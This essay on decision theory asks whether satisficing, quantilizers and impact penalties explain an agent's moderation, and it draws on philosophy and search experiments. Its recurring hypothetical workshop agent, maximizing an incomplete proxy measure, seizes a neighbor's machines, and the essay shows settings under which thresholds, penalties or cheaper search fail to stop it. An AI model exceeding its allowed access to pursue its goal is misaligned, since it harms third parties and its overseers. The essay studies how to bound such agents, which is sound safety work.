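# Whether satisficing, quantilizers and impact penalties explain an agent's moderate demands

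## Maximizing, thresholds and four ways to bound an agent

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that chooses among options to pursue a goal, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Under the standard rule, the agent takes the option with the highest average value by its own measure. Satisficing, quantilizing and impact penalties depart from this rule. A satisficing agent takes an option that is good enough. A quantilizer picks at random from the highest-value portion of ordinary behavior, and an agent under an impact penalty loses points for changing the world around it.

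Economists and psychologists took up satisficing to describe people, who rarely work out the best option and mostly get by anyway. Artificial intelligence researchers worry instead that a machine able to find the best option might find one that nobody wanted. Both groups hope for a rule under which an agent stops at a limited amount. It is less clear whether such a rule explains why the agent stops there or only sets the stopping point at a number somebody chose.

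### Expected utility and the maximizer

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent prefers an outcome. It need not stand for money or pleasure, and it need not be selfish: someone who would rather give to charity than spend the money on lavish dinners simply assigns the gift a higher utility. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

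EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(o) × U(o)

The sum runs over every possible outcome o. Pₐ(o) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is its utility. A maximizer is an agent that picks an option with the highest expected utility, or any one of them if several tie.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* applies the formula to carrying an umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella leaves you dry but encumbered whatever the weather, which is worth 5. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and a maximizer takes the umbrella. If being encumbered is instead worth 4, getting wet 2 and walking free and dry 8, the order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it 4, so a maximizer leaves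 it at home.

So a maximizer's choices depend on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as the ranking of outcomes. Changing the unit or zero point, by multiplying every utility by the same positive number or adding the same amount to each, doesn't affect those choices. Anyone who hopes to make a maximizer less greedy by adjusting its utilities therefore has to change the shape of the utility function.

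Why accept the rule at all? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, and a good part of its appeal comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The theorem concerns prospects, which are lists of consequences with a probability attached to each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives it with three conditions on an agent's preferences:

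- **Ordering.** The agent can compare any two prospects, and if it likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, then it likes P at least as much as R.
- **Continuity.** For any such P, Q and R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good to the agent as Q.
- **Independence.** Mixing P and Q with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not reverse the agent's preference between them.

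If the preferences meet all three conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks prospects just as the agent does. None of the conditions limits which outcomes the agent may prefer. An agent that prefers 100 paperclips to 1,000 can satisfy all three, and it then counts as maximizing a utility function that peaks at 100. Saying that an agent that stops early "maximizes something" therefore tells us little about it, unless we can identify what it maximizes without first watching where it stops.

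### An order for 100 paperclips

The usual example in this literature is a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible. LessWrong's reference entry *paperclip maximizer* traces this machine to Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The example is useful because people don't have strong feelings about paperclips, as they do about curing cancer or winning wars, so it isolates the effect of maximizing.

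In a smaller case, a workshop puts an artificial agent in charge of its machines and asks it for 100 paperclips. The agent can choose among five actions. All the numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Action | Expected clips | Chance of at least 100 clips | Base probability | Impact | Hidden harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| B: slow run | 60 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
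| C: normal run | 100 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 2 | 0 |
| D: overtime | 120 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 5 | 0 |
| E: seize a neighbor's machines | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 200 | 100 |

The first two columns of numbers describe what the action is likely to produce. The base probability is how often a human operator given the same order would take the action. For example, one operator in a hundred would rob the neighbor. The five base probabilities together form the base distribution, which is the record of ordinary behavior. Impact measures how far the action changes the world from a baseline. The baseline here is what happens if the agent does nothing, so A scores zero. Hidden harm is damage that the workshop's owners care about but forgot to mention. The agent has no access to that column. It works from a proxy utility, the measure its designers gave it, which may omit things they care about.

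Suppose the proxy utility is one point per clip. Each option's expected utility is then its expected number of clips, so the maximizer picks E, which scores 1,000 to D's 120. Giving one point per ten clips instead, and adding five points to every outcome, changes the scores to 105 and 17, and the maximizer still picks E.

The maximizer still picks E if the designers score only whether the order for 100 clips is filled, giving one point for at least 100 clips and zero otherwise. The expected utility of each action is then its probability of filling the order, which is 0.95 for D and 0.999 for E, so the maximizer picks E for an extra 4.9 percentage points. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article in an online reference work on making AI systems do what people intend, describes the same problem with a machine told to paint one car pink. A plan with a 0.9999 probability of at least one pink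 car outranks a plan with a 0.999 probability, so the machine has a reason to take extraordinary measures to gain the extra 0.0009.

Suppose the designers had included the harm in the measure by subtracting some number of points for each unit of it. At anything above 8.8 points per unit, E falls below D's 120, and the maximizer runs overtime instead of raiding the neighbor. In this example, then, maximizing goes badly wrong only when the measure is incomplete. Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers and was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a similar case in the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Her agent tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it crashes the market. A complete measure would solve the problem, but limits on the agent are mostly a response to the suspicion that nobody knows how to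 write one.

Even the repaired maximizer makes 120 clips when the workshop asked for 100. It no longer robs people, but it still maximizes the corrected measure.

### What counts as a moderate demand

An agent makes moderate demands when its choices stop well short of the most it could obtain by its own measure. Someone who wants one cup of coffee and pours one cup has small wants, but she doesn't fit this definition because she has obtained everything she wanted. The puzzle is why an agent would leave more when it was available and the agent would have rated it higher.

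David Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, uses "moderation" in a slightly different sense. For him, moderation concerns how much a person wants, while satisficing concerns how she goes about getting it, and he argues that neither guarantees the other. A satisficer can have wild ideas about what is satisfactory; his example is a person whose goal is to be a millionaire by thirty. But an optimizer may need only a modest bundle of goods to be as satisfied as she can be. The workshop agent also becomes an immoderate satisficer if its threshold is 500 expected clips, because the only acceptable action is then to seize the neighbor's machines.

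The modest optimizer is harder to classify, because whether her demands are moderate depends on the measure. She stops early in acquiring goods, but she maximizes her satisfaction. The same thing happens with overtime in the table. D obtains only 12 percent of the clips the agent could have had, but its chance of filling the order is 0.95 out of a possible 0.999, which shows little restraint. People can argue without progress about whether a rule makes an agent moderate if they are using different measures. In the workshop, the measure is the number of clips unless the rule itself replaces it.

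Doing nothing is also moderate on this definition, and so is a slow run that will almost certainly miss the order. A rule that only kept the agent away from E would leave most of its behavior unexplained. The rule should also explain why the agent gets as far as C.

### Four things to bound

Bounded utility limits how much an outcome can be worth, satisficing limits how much the agent requires of an option before accepting it, quantilizing limits how far the agent departs from ordinary behavior, and an impact penalty limits the agent's side effects.

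People often confuse the utility function with the standard of acceptance, partly because of the history of the word "satisficing." Herbert Simon described the idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* in 1955 but did not name it there. He introduced the name in a 1956 follow-up article in *Psychological Review*, according to Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) in *Satisficing*, a survey of the research since then. Simon called the threshold at which an option counts as good enough the "aspiration level," a term psychologists had used since the 1930s.

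Simon gave the example of a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below as unsatisfactory. He represented this with a pay-off of 1 for satisfactory outcomes and 0 for the rest. This is a bounded utility function, the same one that led the paperclip maximizer to go after the neighbor's machines. But Simon's chooser looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and can take the first one it finds without checking for a better one. A maximizer with the same pay-offs compares every action and takes the one most likely to have a satisfactory outcome. Artinger and colleagues report that some economists model satisficing this way, as maximizing the probability of reaching the aspiration level.

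In the table, which actions qualify depends on what "good enough" means. If it means maximizing the chance of 100 clips, the agent picks E. If it means that every possible outcome must contain at least 100 clips, as in Simon's rule, no action qualifies, because even E fails one time in a thousand (Simon let the aspiration level fall when satisfactory options proved hard to find). If it means an expected 100 clips, C, D and E all qualify. Artinger and colleagues also found writers who apply "satisficing" to any decision model that does not optimize. The narrower sense is the useful one here, in which satisficing means accepting an option because it meets a threshold, whether or not a better one is available.

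Schmidtz distinguishes satisficing from optimizing by when the search ends. In a cafeteria line, the satisficer takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough, while the optimizer continues to the end of the line, or until time runs out, and takes the best. Both may choose the same meal, but they do so for different reasons, and for Schmidtz that is enough to keep either rule from reducing to the other. Because both rules can lead to the same choice, an observer who saw an agent stop at C could not tell which rule it had followed.

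Simon's reason for the threshold was that people lack the information and computing power to maximize. He saw no evidence that anyone does the necessary calculations when a choice is at all complex. The paperclip agent doesn't have these limits, since it can read all five rows without effort and see that E has the most clips. Any justification for the house seller's threshold therefore has to be argued again for this agent.

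A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which here is how often a human operator picks each action. The operator picks E one time in a hundred, and the quantilizer's bound keeps it from picking E far more often than that, however many clips E is expected to produce. Unlike a threshold, this limit depends on what people ordinarily do, so the same rule would produce different behavior in two workshops with different habits.

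An impact penalty is a term subtracted from the agent's reward in proportion to how far the agent changes the world from the baseline. The agent still maximizes, but now it maximizes clips minus the penalty. Arbital notes that a machine built for low impact may therefore try as hard as it can to minimize its impact, and so search through strange plans for tiny further reductions. Bounded utility also changes what the agent maximizes without stopping it from maximizing, whereas satisficing and quantilizing keep the same measure and change how the agent uses it to choose. This is why Arbital treats low impact and mild optimization (its name for not trying too hard) as complements, and favors giving an agent both.

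Some of these rules may work better in this example than they would in practice. The one harmful action in the table is also the rarest and has by far the largest impact, so a rule that avoids rare actions or large impacts avoids the harm without detecting it. But common actions can also be harmful, and an action can do serious harm while having only a small measured impact.

Each bound also needs a number: the height of the cap, the threshold, the fraction of ordinary behavior to draw from, or the weight on impact. The only apparent candidate in the workshop is the 100 in the order, which came from the customer.

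## The charge that "enough" is only stipulated

Suppose the workshop agent has a threshold of 100 expected clips, considers the normal run first and takes it. Someone asks why it stopped at 100 when it could have had 1,000, and the designer answers that 100 was enough for it. A critic will reply that this only restates, in decision-theoretic terms, that the agent stopped at 100.

The philosopher Jon Elster asked defenders of satisficing "why people have the aspiration or satisfaction levels they have" (quoted in Tyson 2005, *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*). The same question arises for a quantilizer's fraction and for the weight on an impact penalty.

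### The argument in premises

The full argument has no standard statement. Its parts are scattered through economics and philosophy, and assembled they come to this:

1. A rule explains an agent's moderate demands only if someone can specify its level of "enough" without citing those demands.
2. Designers choose the threshold, the fraction q and the penalty weight so that the agent will behave moderately.
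3. So the rules restate the agent's moderation and do not explain it.

The usual illustration of the first premise comes from Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, in which examiners ask a candidate for a medical degree why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue," which means a power to cause sleep. His only evidence that opium has this power is that people who take it fall asleep. The explanation is circular because its key term can be specified only by citing the fact to be explained. It isn't completely empty, since it attributes the sleep to the opium rather than to the patient's tiredness. But chemists gave a much better explanation when they isolated morphine, which they can identify without observing its effect on anyone.

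The second premise is plausible in the workshop example. Under an impact penalty, the agent's score is its expected clips minus the weight times the impact, and the normal run (C) scores highest at any weight between about 6.7 and 40. A designer who wants the normal run can work out that range, choose a weight of 10, and then say that the agent makes only 100 clips because its weight is 10. She could also adjust a threshold or a quantilizer's fraction until she got the results she wanted.

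But the conclusion doesn't follow. The first premise is about whether anyone can specify the number without looking at the agent's behavior, while the second is about why someone chose it. The designer chose 10 to make the agent behave moderately, but a stranger who has never seen the agent act can still read the 10 in its program.

### What a thermostat explains

A tenant sets her thermostat to 20 degrees because she wants the room at that temperature. The furnace comes on when the room is colder and goes off when it is warmer. The setpoint explains why the room is at 20 degrees on a freezing night, even though she chose it to get this result.

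Two philosophical accounts of explanation help show why. James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* that an explanation should show how the outcome would have differed if someone had intervened to change the factor it cites. If the tenant turns the dial to 23, the room warms to 23, but if she leaves the dial alone and the night gets a few degrees colder, the room stays at 20 as long as the furnace can keep up.

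Peter Lipton, in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, stresses that we usually want to know why one thing happened *rather than* another, and that a good answer cites a difference between the two cases. One of his examples is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in few of them. Syphilis explains why Jones has paresis rather than Smith, who never had syphilis, but not why Jones has it rather than Doe, who had syphilis too.

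Similarly, a thermostat's setpoint explains why the room is at 20 degrees rather than 23, but not why the tenant chose 20. To explain her choice, we need to know about her heating bill or her willingness to wear a sweater indoors.

By contrast, a stone cellar that stays at 12 degrees all year has no dial. Someone could call 12 its setpoint, but the only way to find that number is to measure the air. Saying that the cellar is at 12 degrees because its setpoint is 12 is therefore a dormitive virtue explanation, since it only restates the temperature it is meant to explain.

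So the first premise stands, and it is true of the thermostat. But the fact that somebody chose a number to get a behavior doesn't mean the number can't explain that behavior. The workshop agent is like the thermostat, because its threshold or weight is in its program, where a designer can read it, change it and see what happens.

People are often more like the cellar. Suppose a human operator will accept a normal run, overtime or the raid on the neighbor, but refuses to do less. An observer can infer that her threshold is above 60 expected clips and no higher than 100. If he cites this threshold to explain why she accepts a normal run, his explanation is circular. He could avoid this by having her write down her threshold before she sees the options, as a house seller might write down her lowest price before any offers arrive.

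The argument's second premise is most plausible for machines, because their designers pick numbers to get the behavior they want. But circularity is the bigger danger with people, because we mostly infer their thresholds from their choices.

### Four complaints

"Stipulated" can mean several things, and answering one complaint may not answer the others. The complaint so far has been circularity, which can also affect a theory whose numbers look independent. In *A Satisficing Theory of Epistemic Justification*, Pils (2022) argues that a method of forming beliefs is justified if it reaches a threshold of value, even if a better method exists. In his example, a shopper wants to know whether there are eggs in her fridge. Her memory is 90 percent reliable, yesterday's grocery list is 95 percent reliable, phoning her daughter at home is 99 percent reliable, and going home to check is 99.9 percent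 reliable. Pils puts the threshold at 95 percent, because consulting the list is so easy and going home is excessive. But he also invites readers to adjust the percentages if their intuitions differ. If we adjust the threshold to fit the methods that already seemed reasonable, it can't explain why they are reasonable.

Pils also gives reasons for the number. The threshold rises if the shopper is cooking for important guests. It falls to 90 percent for a second shopper whose lists are less reliable, because his only way to do better is the more costly phone call. These considerations would bear on the threshold even if we had no opinion yet about which method was good enough, and they provide most of the explanation.

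A different complaint is that the threshold is arbitrary, because there is no good reason to choose this level over another. Suppose the workshop's owner draws the number 100 from a hat and makes it the agent's threshold. This isn't circular, because the threshold is known before the agent does anything, but the draw gives nobody a reason to think that 100 is better than 90. Moral philosophers who defend satisficing face the same complaint about how much good is enough.

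Pils considers a more awkward case, in which two methods pass the threshold but support opposite beliefs. A person could then believe something on weekdays and deny it on weekends, on the same evidence. He replies that practical trade-offs, such as the effort of making a call, explain which method she uses. They also limit the switching, because once she has heard from her daughter, she has no practical reason to go back to the less reliable list. I think this reply is fair when the methods differ in effort, but it gives no reason to prefer one of two equally convenient methods.

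A rule may also be incomplete, leaving open what the agent will do even after we know its level. The workshop's threshold of 100 expected clips is an example. By Lipton's standard, it explains why the agent chose the normal run rather than the slow run, which falls short. It can't by itself explain why the agent chose the normal run rather than the raid, because both pass. To explain that, we have to add that the agent looked at the normal run first and was allowed to stop there.

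In a later paper, Tyson studies a two-stage procedure that fills this gap. A threshold narrows the list, and the agent then maximizes a second criterion among the remaining options. In the workshop, the agent picks the normal run if the second criterion is low impact, and the raid if it is the number of clips. The threshold is 100 in both cases, so the second criterion accounts for all of the restraint.

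The last complaint is that the explanation leads to a regress, because whatever sets the level seems to need something else to set it. Similarly, someone who calculates how long to deliberate must first decide how long to spend on that calculation. Pils reports a similar objection from the philosopher Ru Ye, that explaining a belief by the believer's standards only moves the arbitrariness to her choice of standards. Pils answers by appealing to practical stakes, and a persistent critic can ask what sets those. But every explanation stops somewhere. The thermostat explains the room's temperature even if nobody can explain why the tenant prefers that temperature. A regress is a more serious problem when each step is another number that somebody picked to get the right answer.

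### Causes, reasons and reliance

People who disagree about whether a rule "explains" moderation are often asking different questions: what causes the agent's restraint, whether the restraint is reasonable, or whether a designer can rely on it. The threshold drawn from a hat helps explain what causes the restraint, but it doesn't show that stopping at 100 is reasonable.

In *Acting and satisficing*, Tenenbaum imagines selling a house and accepting $150,000 because it is good enough, although he could probably get more by waiting. That seems reasonable. But if a buyer writes down two offers, $150,000 and $160,000, it would be irrational to take the lower one, other things being equal. The lower offer is still good enough, so being good enough can't be what made it reasonable to accept $150,000 in the first case.

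A seller who waits for a better offer faces anxiety and uncertainty that he wouldn't face in choosing the higher of two written offers. But if a defender of satisficing points to this difference, a maximizer can agree with her. The seller settles for less money because he also wants peace of mind, so he may be maximizing across everything he wants. Tenenbaum's dilemma is that a general permission to take what is good enough is implausible, while a permission that depends on the circumstances looks like maximizing with more of the agent's preferences counted.

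Tenenbaum's own answer starts from the agent's ends. Mary wants to run a marathon and to sing. She can't pursue both without limit, so she aims for enough training given that she also sings, and enough singing given that she also trains. There is no exact minute at which more singing would ruin her marathon, but if she always sings for one more moment, she will never be ready. Tenenbaum concludes that she has no maximum to aim at, and that stopping at "enough" is the right policy even for someone who can calculate without limit.

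Mary's threshold for singing therefore comes from something other than her habit of stopping. The threshold is vague, and Tenenbaum thinks it has to be. The account also depends on Mary having more than one end. The workshop agent cares only about clips, so it has no other end to return to.

A designer deciding whether to rely on the agent wants to know whether it will still hold back when its circumstances change. She may not care whether its restraint is reasonable from the agent's point of view. With a threshold of 100, the workshop is safe only as long as the agent considers the normal run before the raid. With a penalty weight of 10, the order doesn't matter. The normal run scores 80, and the raid loses 2,000 points for its impact, so the agent leaves the neighbor alone unless the raid would yield more than 2,080 clips. The designer picked that weight to get the behavior she wanted,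 but she can still calculate when the agent would stop holding back.

The charge that "enough" is only stipulated is officially about what causes the agent's moderate demands. On that question, it is weak against any rule whose setting we can read and change. Much of its appeal comes from a different question, whether the setting is reasonable. Pointing to the number in the program does not show that the number is sensible.

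### Three tests for a rule

We should at least be able to find the level that counts as "enough" without watching the agent stop. Ideally, something besides the desired behavior would also explain that level. The penalty weight of 10 meets only the minimum standard, because the designer chose it to get the normal run. A threshold of 100 taken from the customer's order does better, although we would have to ask the customer why she wanted 100.

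Some researchers try to derive human thresholds from other facts about people. *Explaining Satisficing Through Risk Aversion* (2019) uses data from an earlier experiment to try to explain subjects' chosen aspiration levels by how much they disliked risk. It assumes that subjects maximized expected utility and treated the possible payoffs as equally likely. Such an explanation is independent if we can measure a subject's risk aversion from other choices, such as bets, but circular if we estimate it only from the aspiration levels themselves.

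Tyson offers a different answer to Elster, based on what a person notices. In his model, an option x on a menu A is acceptable if f(x) ≥ θ(A), where f(x) is the option's utility and θ(A) is the threshold for that menu. Faced with four options worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, his chooser notices only that the worst one is worse than the rest, so she accepts any of the other three and her threshold is 1. When the worst option is removed, the problem is simpler, and she notices that the best option beats the other two, so her threshold rises to 3.

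In Tyson's theory, an agent's threshold follows from the preferences it perceives. But the theory also infers those perceptions from the agent's choices, so we would need separate evidence of which options it can tell apart. And an agent that perceives all its preferences has no room to settle for less than its best option. The workshop agent can read every row of the table, so on this account it should take the raid.

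The account needs to predict how the threshold moves when circumstances change, because a threshold that can take any value on any menu will fit almost anything. Frick (2016) notes in *Monotone threshold representations* that such a model rules out only choices that go in a circle, such as accepting C and rejecting B from one menu, then accepting B and rejecting C from another. This makes the model testable, but Frick points out that it is still too general to capture the idea that people choose less well because long menus overload them.

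Frick therefore adds a restriction. An option from menu A is acceptable if its value falls short of the best available by no more than δ(A), and this tolerated shortfall can never shrink when options are added to the menu. Suppose someone accepts either option from any pair but insists on the best of three. A threshold that varies freely with the menu fits these choices, but Frick's model doesn't, because the tolerated shortfall would have to shrink when the third option is added. Since the model rules out some patterns of choice, it could be wrong about people, and this counts in its favor as an explanation.

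Frick cites an experiment by Naresh Malhotra in which consumers chose among hypothetical houses. They picked the house closest to their stated ideal 34 percent of the time from 15 houses and 23 percent of the time from 25. The drop fits the overload story but is weak support on its own, because the success rate of someone choosing at random would also fall, from about 7 percent to 4 percent. The consumers beat chance by a slightly larger factor with 25 houses than with 15.

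The wording of "good enough" affects whether the threshold changes with the agent's options. *Satisficing and substantive values* distinguishes an absolute threshold from a comparative one, which requires an outcome reasonably close to the best available. Suppose the workshop's comparative threshold is 80 percent of the most clips the agent could expect. If the raid is an option, the agent needs 800 clips. Without it, the best option is overtime and the threshold falls to 96, so a normal run is acceptable. An absolute threshold of 100 would be the same in both cases.

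Even when its level is given, a rule can fail to produce moderate choices. The comparative threshold is independent of the agent's restraint and moves predictably, but when the raid is available, it makes the raid the only acceptable option. Tyson's formula also counts maximizing as satisficing with a threshold equal to the highest utility on the menu. An impact penalty can fail in the same way. At a weight of 4, the normal run scores 92 and overtime scores 100. The raid loses 800 points for its impact but still scores 200, so the agent seizes the neighbor's machines.

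## Thresholds that come from the cost of searching

A house seller usually gets offers one at a time, and waiting for the next one takes money and patience. If the expense and delay determine which offers are worth accepting, we can work out her threshold before she accepts one.

In a search like this, satisficing is a stopping rule: the seller takes the first offer that meets her threshold.

### Aspirations that rise and fall

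In Simon's account, a person's aspiration level rises when she finds satisfactory options easily and falls when she has trouble finding any. A seller who hopes for $150,000 and gets three offers at that price in the first weekend starts to hope for more. If nobody offers close to $150,000 in two months, she settles for less, so she doesn't wait forever for an offer nobody will make.

Schmidtz imagines looking for a satisfactory house in an unfamiliar neighborhood and finding one within five minutes. He could take it, decide that his standard was too pessimistic and raise it, or keep looking for another day or two and then take the best house he has found. Some people don't adjust their standard. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told Schmidtz that he had listed the features he wanted and resolved to take the first house with at least 85 percent of them. The first house he saw scored 85 percent,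 and he bought it.

Simon's account predicts whether a threshold will rise or fall, but not by how much. Three good offers in a weekend should raise the seller's threshold, but it could rise to $155,000 or to $200,000.

### What one more offer is worth

Schmidtz describes an optimizer who stops searching when P × G − C is less than zero, where P is the chance that further search will find something better, G is how much better it would be, and C is what the search costs. (Schmidtz uses the better option's utility instead of G, but the comparison with zero works only if we count the improvement over what she already has.) A satisficer needs to know only her threshold and the option in front of her, but this optimizer also needs to know about options she hasn't found yet.

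Suppose every offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each one costs c to obtain. The seller knows this, and she can hold on to the best offer she has received. Call that offer r. The next offer beats it with probability 1 − r, and when it does, it is better by (1 − r)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more search is therefore

(1 − r) × (1 − r)/2 = (1 − r)²/2

The reservation value is the threshold at which the expected gain from one more search equals its cost:

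c = (1 − r)²/2, so r = 1 − √(2c)

She should keep searching while her best offer is below r and stop once it is above r, because another search would then cost more than she can expect to gain. She doesn't have to plan several searches ahead. Her best offer can't get worse, so if one more search isn't worth its cost now, it won't be worth it later either.

| Cost per search | Reservation value | Average number of searches | Average accepted offer | Average left after search costs |
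|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The last column matches the reservation value r because she would be equally happy to have r for certain or to start searching.

Suppose offers are spread evenly between $100,000 and $200,000. If waiting for each offer costs the seller $2,000 in upkeep and lost time, she should accept anything above $180,000. If it costs $8,000, she should accept anything above $160,000. We can calculate these thresholds from her bills and the local market without watching her sell a house, so they don't depend on the behavior they explain. We can also predict that her threshold will rise when waiting gets cheaper or buyers get richer.

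Those movements resemble Simon's, except in how the seller responds to bad luck. A seller who knows the market keeps her threshold at 0.8 after ten bad offers, because she learns nothing from them about the eleventh. Simon's seller lowers hers, which would be sensible if she were still learning what buyers will pay.

Costs can also explain why people don't start searching. Schmidtz points out that someone who moved house every month would always be paying for better housing and never enjoying it. Suppose a search costs 0.02 per house and moving costs another 0.1. After both costs, the search is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so someone whose home is worth 0.75 should stay put, even though the house she would end up buying is worth 0.9 on average.

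However, this moderation depends on the cost of searching. When the cost of a search falls to a quarter of what it was, the gap between the reservation value and the best possible offer halves. As the cost approaches zero, the reservation value approaches 1, and the seller accepts only the best possible offer.

The same thing happens in the workshop if the agent can't read the table and has to come up with plans one at a time, in the same proportions as the human operators use them. Its best plan so far is the normal run, worth 100 clips. The next plan will be overtime with probability 0.09, for a gain of 20 clips, or the raid on the neighbor with probability 0.01, for a gain of 900. The expected gain from another look is 1.8 + 9 = 10.8 clips. If each look uses 12 clips' worth of machine time, the reservation value is 97 and the agent stops at the normal run. If each look uses only 5 clips'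 worth, the reservation value is 500 and the agent keeps looking until it finds the raid.

Even when each look costs 12 clips, the agent takes the raid if that is the first acceptable plan it finds, which happens one time in 40. The original agent can read all five rows at no cost, so its reservation value is 1,000. A designer who relied on search costs to restrain the agent would lose that restraint as computing got cheaper.

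### An experiment with sums of money

It is hard to tell from ordinary choices whether people search like this. Someone who picks a worse option may have preferred it, or she may never have noticed the better one. A threshold will fit almost any set of choices if we can assume she looked at the options in whatever order suits our theory. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, proposed recording how a person's provisional choice changes as she thinks, and worked out what the record should look like if she stops at a threshold.

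Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, put this into practice with students at New York University. Each option was an amount of money written out in words as a series of additions and subtractions. The lists had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option took either three or seven operations to work out. Most amounts were small, but a few were much larger, up to a limit of $35. The students presumably wanted more money, so the experimenters knew which option was best, but the students had to do arithmetic to find out.

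In the first version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option almost 38 percent of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 per round. They missed it about 7 percent of the time when choosing among ten short sums and 65 percent of the time when choosing among forty long ones.

The second version had 76 students and 1,066 lists. Students had up to two minutes and could change their selection whenever they liked. The experimenters paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment, which the students learned only afterward, so they had an incentive to always select the best option they had found so far.

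If a student works out one sum at a time, each switch should be to a larger amount. For almost 70 percent of the students, more than 90 percent of switches fit this pattern. Caplin and colleagues also compared each student with 1,000 simulated students who switched at random, and 68 of the 76 real students were more consistent than at least 95 percent of the simulated ones.

That shows that most students searched one option at a time, but not that they had a threshold. For each type of list, though, the experimenters found a fixed amount such that most students stopped early if they had found something better than it and kept going if they hadn't. With ten options, the estimated threshold was $9.54 for short sums and $6.36 for long ones. This is what the search-cost account predicts, because long sums take more effort to check. (The introduction to a draft of the paper describes the effect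 of complexity the other way around.)

The effect of list length is harder to explain. With forty short sums, the estimated threshold was $15.54. But checking one more sum takes the same effort on a long list as on a short one, and the chance that it will be a good one is also the same. If we apply the earlier reasoning to the amounts in this experiment, a student who stops at $9.54 acts as if the effort of checking another sum is worth about 36 cents, while one who stops at $15.54 acts as if it is worth about 8 cents. These figures are rough, since they ignore the clock, but the gap is large. Perhaps the students aimed higher because the best option on a long list is usually better than the best on a short one.

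The random payment moment was more likely to come early in the round than late, so the longer a student searched, the smaller the chance that a better find would count. An optimal threshold would therefore fall during the round, but Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that the students' thresholds did. They suggest that the students were using a rule of thumb that works reasonably well in many settings.

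The experimenters also considered whether the students had looked at every option but miscalculated. This explanation fit the data only if the errors were very large, and even then it predicted that students would do better on long, complicated lists than they did. It also didn't easily explain why they almost always switched to larger amounts.

Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure. The subjects were good at picking the best of the items they had seen, and their rule for stopping combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

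### Is this just maximizing?

As with Tenenbaum's house seller, a critic can say that someone with a reservation value is maximizing what she has left after expenses, not satisficing.

*We Are Optimizers*, an undated philosophy manuscript, makes this argument about a holiday. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan was on the Italian Riviera and could have gone to Rome. She would have been happier in Rome, but she was content to stay. The manuscript supposes that she has seven days left, that a day on the Riviera is worth 10 and a day in Rome is worth 12, that the journey takes a day, and that the hassle of travelling subtracts 2. Going to Rome is then worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70, the same as staying (7 × 10 = 70). If the hassle were slightly worse, staying would be optimal, even though Rome is the better place to be.

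The critic is right that a seller who knows her costs and the market can't do better on average than by using the reservation value. She accepts a moderate sale price because this maximizes the amount she expects to keep after costs. The explanation still isn't circular, because her costs explain why she accepted $185,000 rather than holding out for $195,000, whatever we call her decision rule.

The critic is less clearly right about people. Schmidtz objects that redescribing every satisficer as a subtle optimizer credits people with calculations they often don't perform and couldn't perform with the information they have. But he thinks satisficing needs a purpose. Someone who wants her life as a whole to go well has reason to settle for a "good enough" house, because a shorter search leaves time for her family and her work. Whether it could be rational to settle without any such purpose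 is a separate question.

We can tell the two kinds of seller apart by changing the cost of getting each offer. Suppose both accept anything above 0.8, and then this cost falls from 0.02 to 0.005. The optimizer raises her threshold to 0.9, so she now rejects an offer of 0.85. A satisficer who had decided that 0.8 was good enough still accepts it. The students in the experiment fall in between, because their thresholds responded to the difficulty of the sums but also to the length of the list, which shouldn't have mattered.

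### Deciding how long to decide

The formula for the reservation value assumes that the seller knows her costs and the range of offers. If she doesn't, finding out takes effort too, which brings back the regress of deciding how long to deliberate.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this regress with saving for retirement. A person has to choose how much to save. Because thinking takes time and effort, she also has to choose how to think about that choice, and then how to choose between ways of thinking. Each new level seems to improve the description of her problem for the same reason as the last, but it also makes the description less like a problem that a person with limited time could face.

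Jon Elster proposes to end the regress by stopping deliberation at some level and doing something good enough. Thorstad doesn't see how this helps. A satisficer has to choose an aspiration level, an order for looking at the options and a procedure for revising the level in light of new evidence. She can deliberate about each of these, so the regress continues. *We Are Optimizers* agrees that satisficing faces the same regress, and suggests that in practice people break it by not deciding some things. Someone choosing shoes for a party usually considers only the shoes she owns, without having decided to limit herself to them.

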